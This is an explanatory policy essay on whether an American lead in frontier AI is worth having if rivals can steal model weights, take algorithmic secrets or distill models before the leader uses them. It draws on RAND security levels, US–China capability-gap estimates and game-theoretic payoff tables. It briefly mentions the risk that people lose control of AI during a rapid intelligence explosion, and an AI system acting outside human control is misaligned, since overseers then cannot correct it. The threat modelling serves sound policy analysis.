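# Whether a lead in AI matters if the leading lab's models can be stolen before they are used

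## The question and the terms needed to follow it

US artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the US government commonly justify the speed of AI development by the need to stay ahead of rivals, above all China. Critics reply that an AI model is a computer file, so a rival who copies the file has the model without having built it. If that happens before the leader has used the model, they argue, being first was worth little, and the leader gained nothing from the sacrifices it made for speed, such as cutting time for safety testing. The strength of this argument depends on what a rival can take, how soon, and what the rival can do with it.

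Speed is official US policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported bipartisan support at a congressional hearing for keeping the American lead. A month later, Representative Babin (2026) urged the country in *Trump sees the China threat* to do "whatever it takes" to win. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further, arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people intend.

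Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, presents an AI lab's case that a lead matters. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

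In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up often makes competitors speed up too. They conclude that a lead is worth something, but not enough to exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to other technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks models are easy to steal, but in *Situational Awareness* (2024) he concludes that America must win the race and must therefore lock down its labs.

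Racing means developing AI mainly to reach a capability before others do. A company that works fast because customers pay for better products is not racing, though outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, uses "AGI racing" more narrowly, for the view that major actors serve their own interests by speeding up to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields) before competitors can. Anthropic and the writers Arbel and Tokson both object that the word "race" implies a finish line where none exists, although Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead and Arbel and Tokson want it to stop thinking in those terms.

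### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Current examples come from families such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections from one layer to the next. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. People also use "the weights" to mean the file that stores these numbers.

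Training is the process of finding good values for the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text, images or audio through the network, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on examples from a particular field, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not.

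Compute means the chips and computing time that all this uses. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, counting compute, data and specialist staff.

Inference means running the trained model to get an answer or a piece of work. It takes compute too, and newer "reasoning" models need more because they write out long intermediate steps before answering. Businesses typically use a frontier model through an application programming interface (API). They send a request to servers that the developer controls, the model runs there, and the customer receives only the output, without access to the weights.

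Some developers publish the weights instead. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came with a promise of "open weights", and according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), it can compete with the latest models from leading US labs. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal one. The argument about theft concerns models whose developers keep the weights private.

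It also concerns models that nobody outside the lab has seen. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that frontier labs increasingly rely on their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* identifies internal models as likely targets for China, both future products still in testing and specialised models that help with AI research. A thief could be using one of these models before the lab had started selling it.

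### Why a copy costs so little

Stealing a copy of a model spares the thief nearly all the work and expense of making it. According to Toner, the thief does not need a world-class team, months of research time, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that go into training. The thief does have to move a file of perhaps several terabytes. Sending that much data out over a monitored network would be conspicuous, but it could fit on one large hard drive.

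*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it, known as inference. The figures are old now, but the proportions are instructive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words.

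RAND found that a thief who has a model's weights needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture to run the copy. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parts fit together, and an expert might work it out from the weights.

Running a model, called inference, can cost little per word and still be expensive at a large scale. A frontier model that serves millions of people, or works on thousands of problems at once, needs data centres full of advanced chips. Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still needs the chips to run it.

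### What a rival can take

A model's weights are the most directly useful thing to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that whoever holds them can run the model immediately and train it further, without doing any research of their own. The developer's usage limits and monitoring no longer apply. But the stolen weights contain only one model, as it was on the day of the theft. When the developer trains a better one, the thief must steal again or know how to build one.

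Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab train or run better models with the same resources. They include the design of the network, the sequence of training steps, ways of cleaning data, techniques for reducing the cost of inference, and practical knowledge of what fails. Toner notes that such a secret often comes to a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers regularly take secrets with them in their heads when they change employers. Monitoring for large data transfers will not detect secrets that leave this way.

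Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so a developer using two-year-old methods needs roughly eight times the compute for the same result.

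They also give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for the answers people prefer. A rival that stole this method before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. It would still have needed its own chips, data and engineers. Weights and secrets are not wholly separate, because someone with the weights can recover some of the methods used to produce them.

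Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. It requires no break-in. Google researchers developed the original form in 2015, and labs routinely apply it to their own products. For example, Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Its use by competitors is contested. A rival lab opens accounts with the developer, sends huge numbers of requests through the API, and trains its own model on the replies, in breach of the developer's terms of service.

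Toner insists that a rival cannot steal a whole model through distillation. Distillation lets the rival speed up or skip some phases of development, mainly creating training data, but the rival still has to do the rest. An outsider also cannot distil from a model before the lab releases it, because the model has to answer the outsider's requests. A thief inside the lab's network, however, could take the model's weights on the day training ends.

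Training datasets and chip designs are also worth stealing. Datasets have some of the same value as distilled outputs. Chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those.

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how well a lab protects its weights usually refer to a scale that RAND published in 2024, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. The scale defines each security level (SL) by the kind of attacker it should stop.

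| Level | Attack that the lab's defences should stop | Rough size of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, or insiders at the lab | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources |
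| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks at its level, but it is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The same intelligence agency may also appear in both the SL4 and SL5 rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of the SL5 type, so the level a lab needs depends partly on how badly a government wants its model.

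Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to algorithmic secrets, which they call insights. The extended scale has the same five attackers but different defences, because a lab can confine weights to a few servers but cannot confine what its staff know in the same way. A lab may be at different levels for the two. In their example, it pursues level 4 for its weights while keeping its insights at level 2.

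### The parties

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI compete for the same customers and researchers, and each company's nearest competitor is usually another US company, not a Chinese one. "Staying ahead" can therefore mean either that the US keeps its lead over China or that one company keeps its lead over its US rivals. People who argue for speed often conflate the two.

The labs are also private companies up against attackers that private companies do not normally face. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), written by a group that includes security professionals and RAND researchers, describes the threat from nation-states as more than any company can handle alone.

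The US government promotes the AI industry and restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. It does not build frontier models itself, and Toner warned the Senate that Congress and the executive branch know little about what happens inside the labs that do.

Anthropic believes China is the only other country with well-funded labs near the frontier. These include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax. Anthropic says they are close because of talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation, but are held back by a shortage of compute. Toner gives more weight to the labs' own inventiveness and thinks policy should not assume that Chinese progress depends on theft alone.

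The Chinese government is a separate party from China's AI companies. It has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and it has intelligence services of the kind that SL5 describes. A Chinese company that distils an American model through paid accounts has different abilities, and perhaps different aims, from a Chinese agency that breaks into an American data centre. An agency that stole the weights might give them to a domestic lab or keep them for its own hacking and military work.

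Situational Awareness adds Russia, Iran and North Korea to the list of states whose hackers a lab should worry about. None of them has labs that could build a frontier model in the near future, so theft would give them a model they had no prospect of making, rather than help them catch up in a race they had already joined.

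## What a lead is and when it is worth having

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability by its own work. News reports more often describe a capability gap, the difference between two models' scores on the same test. A longer lead doesn't always mean a larger gap. A rival a year behind may have a model that is only slightly worse if progress at the frontier is slow, but if progress is fast, a rival three months behind may be unable to do work that the leader's model finishes easily.

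Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, while models that do not reason have improved by only 6. A one-year lead is therefore worth 14 points at the first rate and 6 at the second.

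In economists' terms, a lab's latest model is a stock, an amount that exists at one moment, and its pace of improvement is a flow, a rate of change. That pace depends on the lab's researchers, methods and chips, and increasingly on its own models. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from under 1% to 26%, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. A thief who takes the weights normally gets only the stock, and the leader keeps its pace of improvement.

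Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft that would transfer both. In Situational Awareness, he imagines China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher, a system that can do most of the work of developing better AI. Even if China had been far behind, it could then use copies of the system to do AI research, and he expects any US lead would vanish.

### How far ahead US models are

In recent estimates, the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the size of the gap varies. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated by then.

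CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimated these abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The US model closest in ability to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then about 8 months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap had appeared to be about 2 months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust, because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them.

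The same results show how large a capability gap 8 months can be. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. The gap varied by test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they got 44% and 78%.

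Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones, regardless of country, by an average of 4 months since January 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap in hacking ability alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, was 4 months behind on short tasks and nearly 7 months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported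 that a Chinese model from October had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same.

Other estimates compare scores rather than measuring the lead in time. On 23 July 2026, ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a 6% gap in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same day, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The average gap can evidently be small while the gap in a field that matters to armies and intelligence services is very large.

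By October the overall shortfall was down to about 3%, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Two months later Huxiu reported that the gap had widened, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, compared with 4 in January. Artificial Analysis had since changed its test to give more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model must carry out by itself, so the January and December figures are not on the same scale. But a burst of US releases also contributed to the wider gap, raising the best US score by 7 points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

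Converting points into months is awkward because models arrive in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three methods: matching the trailing model to the next frontier model above it, matching it to the next one below, or comparing smooth lines fitted to each side's progress. The choice of method changes the result in Epoch AI's data. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which put it 5 months behind the model above it, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), and 8 months behind the one below, GPT-5 (150). It also scored nearly 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same week, and at 14 points a year that gap is about 7 months.

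All these estimates count from the day a model reached the public, and a lab may have been using it for months by then. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant argued that Chinese models were less than 2 months behind, because Kimi K2.6 in April slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Another replied that Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi within a couple of weeks of finishing it, which would make the true gap about 6 months. The 6-month figure is one person's guess, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

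The measured gap may also understate how long Chinese labs would need on their own, because distillation has helped some of them. If it has saved them several months, the gap without it would be several months longer.

### What a leader can do with a lead

The only company with a capability can charge whatever customers will pay for it. It loses that pricing power, sometimes abruptly, when a competitor releases an equal product. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model of similar ability that came out 5 months later. If the leader's model is stolen, the leader keeps what it has already earned, and the stolen copy threatens its later sales less if the thief cannot sell it openly. An intelligence agency that keeps the copy for itself takes no customers.

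Military advantage depends much more on exclusivity. Suppose one country has a model that finds unknown flaws in software and plans to use them in a surprise attack. If the other country steals the model before the attack, it can find and fix many of those flaws in its own systems, and attack in return. The first country then loses the advantage of surprise, much as the US lost its nuclear monopoly when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. But theft does not undo what the first country has already done. If it had already gained hidden access to the other country's networks, it might keep that access.

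The effect of theft on bargaining depends on what the leader offers. Access to the model is worth little to a government that already has a copy, but a promise to slow future development may still be worth a great deal, because stealing the current model does not give the thief the leader's later ones.

Repairing one's own defences is the use of a lead that keeps the most value after a theft. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A hospital that uses a new model to find and fix a flaw in its software remains protected against that flaw whoever runs the model later, but it is still exposed to any flaws it has not fixed by the time of the theft. Each week of exclusive access is therefore useful even if it ends before the work is complete, whereas half the preparation for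 a surprise attack may be useless.

The last use of a lead is to give the developer time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, discusses a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built, and a safety range, which is the highest capability it can handle safely. When the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to hold back until safety research catches up. A lead makes this easier because the developer can pause for a while and still be ahead.

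Theft takes away the leader's freedom to pause, since the rival may push on with the stolen model while the leader is still testing its own. But the leader keeps what its researchers have learned, which would protect people on both sides if the rival adopted it too.

A lab that rushes to gain a lead may give up part of the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a lab develops AI twice as fast, a better model replaces each one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability and to use them for safety research.

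### How long the leader has a capability to itself

A simple model helps to show when theft matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Start the clock on the day the leader first has some new capability, and count in months:

- L is the time the rival needs to reach the capability by its own work.
- T is the time until the rival steals it.
- A is the time the rival then needs to put the stolen goods to use.
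- U is the time the leader needs to use the capability for its purpose.

The rival gets the capability by whichever route is quicker, so the leader's exclusive period is:

exclusive period = min(L, T + A)

If the purpose requires exclusivity, as a surprise attack does, the lead helps only when the exclusive period is longer than U. The table shows three cases in which the leader needs 6 months.

| Case | L | T | A | Exclusive period | Longer than U = 6? |
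|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early theft from a distant rival's target | 12 | 2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Late theft from the same target | 12 | 10 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Early theft by a close rival | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | No |

In the first case, the leader is 12 months ahead but has the capability to itself for only 5 months, one fewer than it needs. In the second, better security delays the theft to month 10. The thief would have the copy working in month 13, but the rival matches the capability through its own work in month 12, so the theft doesn't affect the lead. The theft makes no difference in the third case either, because the rival needs only 4 months to catch up, which leaves the leader short of time with or without a thief.

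Security can therefore lengthen the exclusive period only up to L. If the true lead over China is near the bottom of the measured range, about 4 months, preventing theft adds little to the exclusive period. If unreleased models and past distillation mean the true lead is a year or more, preventing theft could add many months. The leader can also gain by shortening U, for example by starting to prepare hospitals and power companies to install fixes while the model is still in development.

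A leader keeps some of its lead even if a rival steals every new model. With T = 2 and A = 3, the rival has each model working 5 months after the leader first had it, so the rival stays 5 months behind instead of 12. The size of that gap in capability depends on the leader's pace. At Epoch AI's 14 points a year, 5 months is about 6 points. If the leader doubled its pace, 5 months would be about 12 points, almost as many as a full year's lead is now. Even if the rival steals each model on the day training ends, making T zero, it still has to get the model running, so it stays A months behind.

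The formula assumes that the rival's own catch-up time stays the same after a theft. If the stolen model were the automated AI researcher that Aschenbrenner fears, it would speed up the rival's research and shorten that time. The leader may not know T either. A lab can take months to notice a break-in, so a government might be planning around an exclusive period that is already over.

### How large a lead dominance would take

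The most ambitious reason to seek a lead is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate all rivals. Those who want to race for this advantage often assume that the first country to build AGI would have it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this by dividing AI progress into capability levels. Today's best AI is at capability level 1, or CL-1, and later systems reach CL-2, CL-3 and so on. Advocates of racing seem to believe that at some level N, a country could dominate everyone at the level just below. But a one-level lead may never be enough, and a country may need to be at CL-30 while its rivals are still at CL-15.

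The history of earlier general-purpose technologies led Ding and Dafoe to doubt that advances in AI would quickly produce military dominance, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find some support for that doubt in the same history. If military strength still depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, better software alone will not supply them, and robots may be unable to manufacture them quickly. A big lead may also be hard to build, because more compute and data bring diminishing returns, so each step forward takes the leader more resources than a follower needs to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add theft as a further obstacle, provided that the thief is skilled enough to use and improve what it steals.

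In the exclusive-period model, if a rival is good enough at theft to stay 5 months behind, the leader has to climb three levels of the ladder a month to stay 15 levels ahead. If the rival is 12 months behind, the leader has to climb only one and a quarter levels a month, which is less than half as fast.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, might supply that speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this for the sake of argument, but reply that such a rapid process also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that a country that does not control its AI has no decisive advantage to use. They do not regard the matter as settled. For example, AI could help labs stop intrusions, and gains in algorithmic efficiency might produce large leads despite diminishing returns elsewhere.

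In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that a much smaller lead, even one of months, could give a decisive military advantage if the lead is in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This implies that the levels of the ladder will come very quickly or that a few of them will be enough for such an advantage.

However, he thinks a lead of only months is too short for safety. A lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe and to get through the volatile period around an intelligence explosion. With a lead of one to two months, he expects a breakneck arms race with no room for safety. A theft that shortened the lead from years to months could therefore leave the United States ahead but without that margin, which he considers the main benefit of a lead.

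The measured gap of roughly 4 to 8 months lies between Aschenbrenner's two cases, closer to the bad one, although no lab is known to have lost its frontier weights to China. In 2024 he expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they could protect their algorithmic secrets. If they are only months ahead because their methods leaked, better security could lengthen the lead. If Chinese labs have kept up mainly through their own research, as Toner's account of their inventiveness suggests, even perfect security would leave the United States with less time than he thinks safety requires.

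## The argument that racing without security is pointless

The case against racing without security has four premises:

1. The benefit a country or lab seeks from racing depends on having something its rival lacks.
2. The rival can take the leader's models or methods.
3. Taking them transfers most of the advantage.
4. The rival can take them before the leader has used them.

If all four are true, racing without security does not secure the benefit that was the reason for racing.

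Military superiority is the clearest example of a benefit that depends on the rival not having the same technology. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition beat the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Iraq had at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, so Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided weapons and better sensors. Iraq would have been much harder to beat with the same equipment.

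Time for safety work can also depend on no one else having the model. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes and disputes a "plan C" that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Under this plan, safety-minded companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. If a less careful company steals the model in the first week and can run it, the time for safety work is nearly gone. The argument does not apply to sales already made or software already repaired, because a theft does not undo them.

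*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a break-in at OpenAI in July as evidence that rivals can get in. Researchers from a security startup, Hacktron, took over two employee accounts. *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* (Uko, 2026) reports that they reached the company's internal code, proposed a harmless change as proof, and received a $6,500 reward for reporting the flaws. Access to code could reveal a lab's methods, but copying the weights is a separate task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

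Stealing some models transfers more of the leader's advantage than stealing others. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would help China little, but that stealing an AGI would help it a great deal. A theft comes too early for the leader if it happens before the leader has done what it set out to do with the model.

The premises also imply only that theft can happen. A small chance of theft would be a poor reason to call racing pointless, so the argument works only if theft is likely.

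### Worth less, worth nothing, or worse than nothing

People draw three different conclusions from the argument: that a lead is worth less than it appears, that it is worth nothing, and that racing is worse than holding back because it arms the rival. Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how far apart they are. Let V be the value of a lead that nobody steals, q the chance that a rival steals the model before the leader has used it, and s the share of the value that the leader then loses. On average, the lead is worth:

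V × (1 − q × s)

If V is 10, q is one half and s is 0.8, the lead is worth 6.

A lead loses some value whenever q and s are both above zero, so the claim that it is worth less needs almost no further assumptions. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes this claim when it argues that the loser of a race could steal the winner's weights, so the winner would not stay ahead for long. But a lead worth 6 may still justify racing. If the added downsides of racing, including a higher risk of an accident, come to 5, the leader gains 1. An argument against racing on this ground therefore has to estimate those downsides as well.

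A lead is worth nothing only if theft is certain and the leader loses everything. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* describes such a world, in which anyone can easily steal any model. Training would bring no profit or military advantage, so AGI would arrive only if some rich group paid for it as philanthropy. Jordan does not think we live in that world. State agencies could almost certainly steal from the big labs, and organised criminals or rival companies perhaps could, but most private individuals could not. A lab that loses its model to one intelligence agency is still ahead of everyone else.

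Racing can be a mistake even if the lead is worth something. If q and s are both 0.9, the lead is still worth 1.9, but racing costs 5, so it is a clear loss. "Pointless" is therefore an overstatement, but the practical advice is the same.

Racing may also harm the leader by arming the rival. Suppose the rival's copy does the leader 4 units of harm, beyond the loss of the lead itself. With an even chance of theft, the average harm is 2, which turns the gain of 1 in the first example into a loss of 1. This conclusion also assumes that the rival was not about to build an equally good model anyway, that the rival's having the model hurts the leader by more than whatever the leader still gains, and that holding back keeps the model out of the rival's hands. If a lab waits two years and then builds the same model behind the same weak defences, the rival still gets it, two years later.

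The evidence on whether China would match American models without stealing them is mixed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the claim that most Chinese progress comes from theft or distillation. It points out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Those figures strongly suggest that China would keep making progress without American models, but they do not show how soon it would match a particular unreleased one.

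US officials recently faced a case of this kind, according to an Axios report of 6 December reposted in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption, the scrambling that keeps messages and bank transfers private. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. This is the arming argument applied to a single capability, and it is unusually strong here because the United States depends heavily on encryption and so has much to lose if the work is copied.

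In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri reaches a similar conclusion without relying on theft. He rejects the belief that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race, arguing that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last. He cites a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that racing without rules gives adversaries the same dangerous capabilities. The shrinking gap is evidence that leads were short, but it doesn't show how much of the catching up came from theft. If most of it came from published research and Chinese engineering, better security would have done little to stop it.

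### The stolen automated researcher

Aschenbrenner accepts all four premises and still wants the United States to race, but with secure labs. He writes in Situational Awareness that if China can steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets, "none of that matters", referring to the trillions of dollars and the work of the best minds.

The theft Aschenbrenner fears most is China stealing an automated AI researcher just as an American lab is about to run many copies of it and start an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own, and it might reach superintelligence first by skipping precautions that an American lab would take. The United States would then feel forced to hurry as well. Aschenbrenner thinks a lab may need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, or give much of its compute to safety research, but in this scenario an American lab could do neither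 without risking falling behind.

Aschenbrenner says that theft would eliminate any American lead, but that depends on chips as well as weights. Suppose that an American lab needs 6 months to get from the automated researcher to superintelligence, and that China has stolen the automated researcher but has a quarter as many chips. If the speed of research is proportional to the number of chips, China needs 24 months and the lab finishes 18 months earlier. With equal numbers of chips, the two finish together. Aschenbrenner expects China to be able to match or exceed American computing capacity, partly because in a decade it built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If he is wrong, the lead would not disappear, but the theft would still be serious because China might need far more than 24 months without the stolen system.

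Theft would also weaken the settlement he hopes for. He wants the United States, once it is clearly going to win, to offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against spreading dangerous AI. He expects China to accept because it will know it has lost, but a government with its own copy of the automated researcher would have much less reason to think it had lost.

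Aschenbrenner sees two bad options if security is not ready in time. The United States could continue and deliver superintelligence to China, or it could wait until its defences are ready and risk losing the lead. He wants to avoid this choice by starting the security work years in advance, which he thinks is worth the resulting slowdown in research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, similarly treats fixing the labs' vulnerabilities as necessary for a lasting advantage over China, whether or not the government runs its own superintelligence project.

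Harjas starts from the same scenario and argues that it makes no sense for America to let the labs push the frontier until they are secure against attacks by states. A theft would leave them with no lead to use for safety work. *The Leopold model*, a response to Aschenbrenner, also opposes pushing faster towards AGI, and names better security as one of the things that would have to change first.

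Whether waiting for better security makes sense depends on how long the wait would be and what China would do during it. Aschenbrenner thinks protecting weights against states probably takes many years of preparation. Most recent estimates of the American lead are between 4 and 8 months. If China kept up its pace, a pause of even one year would use up the whole lead, and the American labs would end up well protected but behind. Harjas's policy works better if much of the security can be in place within months, or if Chinese labs have been relying on American models and methods, because a pause at the frontier would then slow them too.

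### The payoff tables

*Against racing to AGI* treats theft as one of several reasons not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a standard tool of game theory, a table that gives each country a score for every combination of racing and holding back. They build four versions, adding one part of their argument each time. The scores below are for one country, and the rival's are the mirror image.

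| Outcome for the country | The pro-racing view | Adding the risks of a race | Doubting that the winner will dominate | Adding cooperation and deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the pro-racing view, the competition between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the country scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is the dominant choice because it scores higher in both cases, so both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Adding the risks of a race, such as war or loss of control over AI, lowers the score for a mutual race to 1, but racing is still dominant because holding back while the rival races scores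 0.

*Against racing to AGI* then lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may be unable to dominate its rivals. Theft is one reason the winner might fail to do so. The others are the difficulty of building a large enough lead and the chance that a desperate rival would sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. The table doesn't show how much of the one-point cut comes from theft.

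After the cut, racing and holding back both score 3 against a rival that holds back, so racing is no longer strictly dominant. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, scoring 1 where holding back scores 0. If the rival races with probability p, racing scores 3 − 2p on average and holding back scores 3 − 3p, so racing is better by p whenever there is any chance that the rival races.

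In the last column, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the score for mutual restraint to 5 because they think cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers. Holding back now scores 5 − 5p, which is better than racing as long as the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so the two-thirds threshold is only an illustration. It does show that cooperation, more than theft, makes holding back the better choice. Theft could have a larger effect by itself if it cut the value of racing alone further. If racing alone scored 2 and mutual restraint still scored 3, holding back would be better whenever the rival was less likely than not to race.

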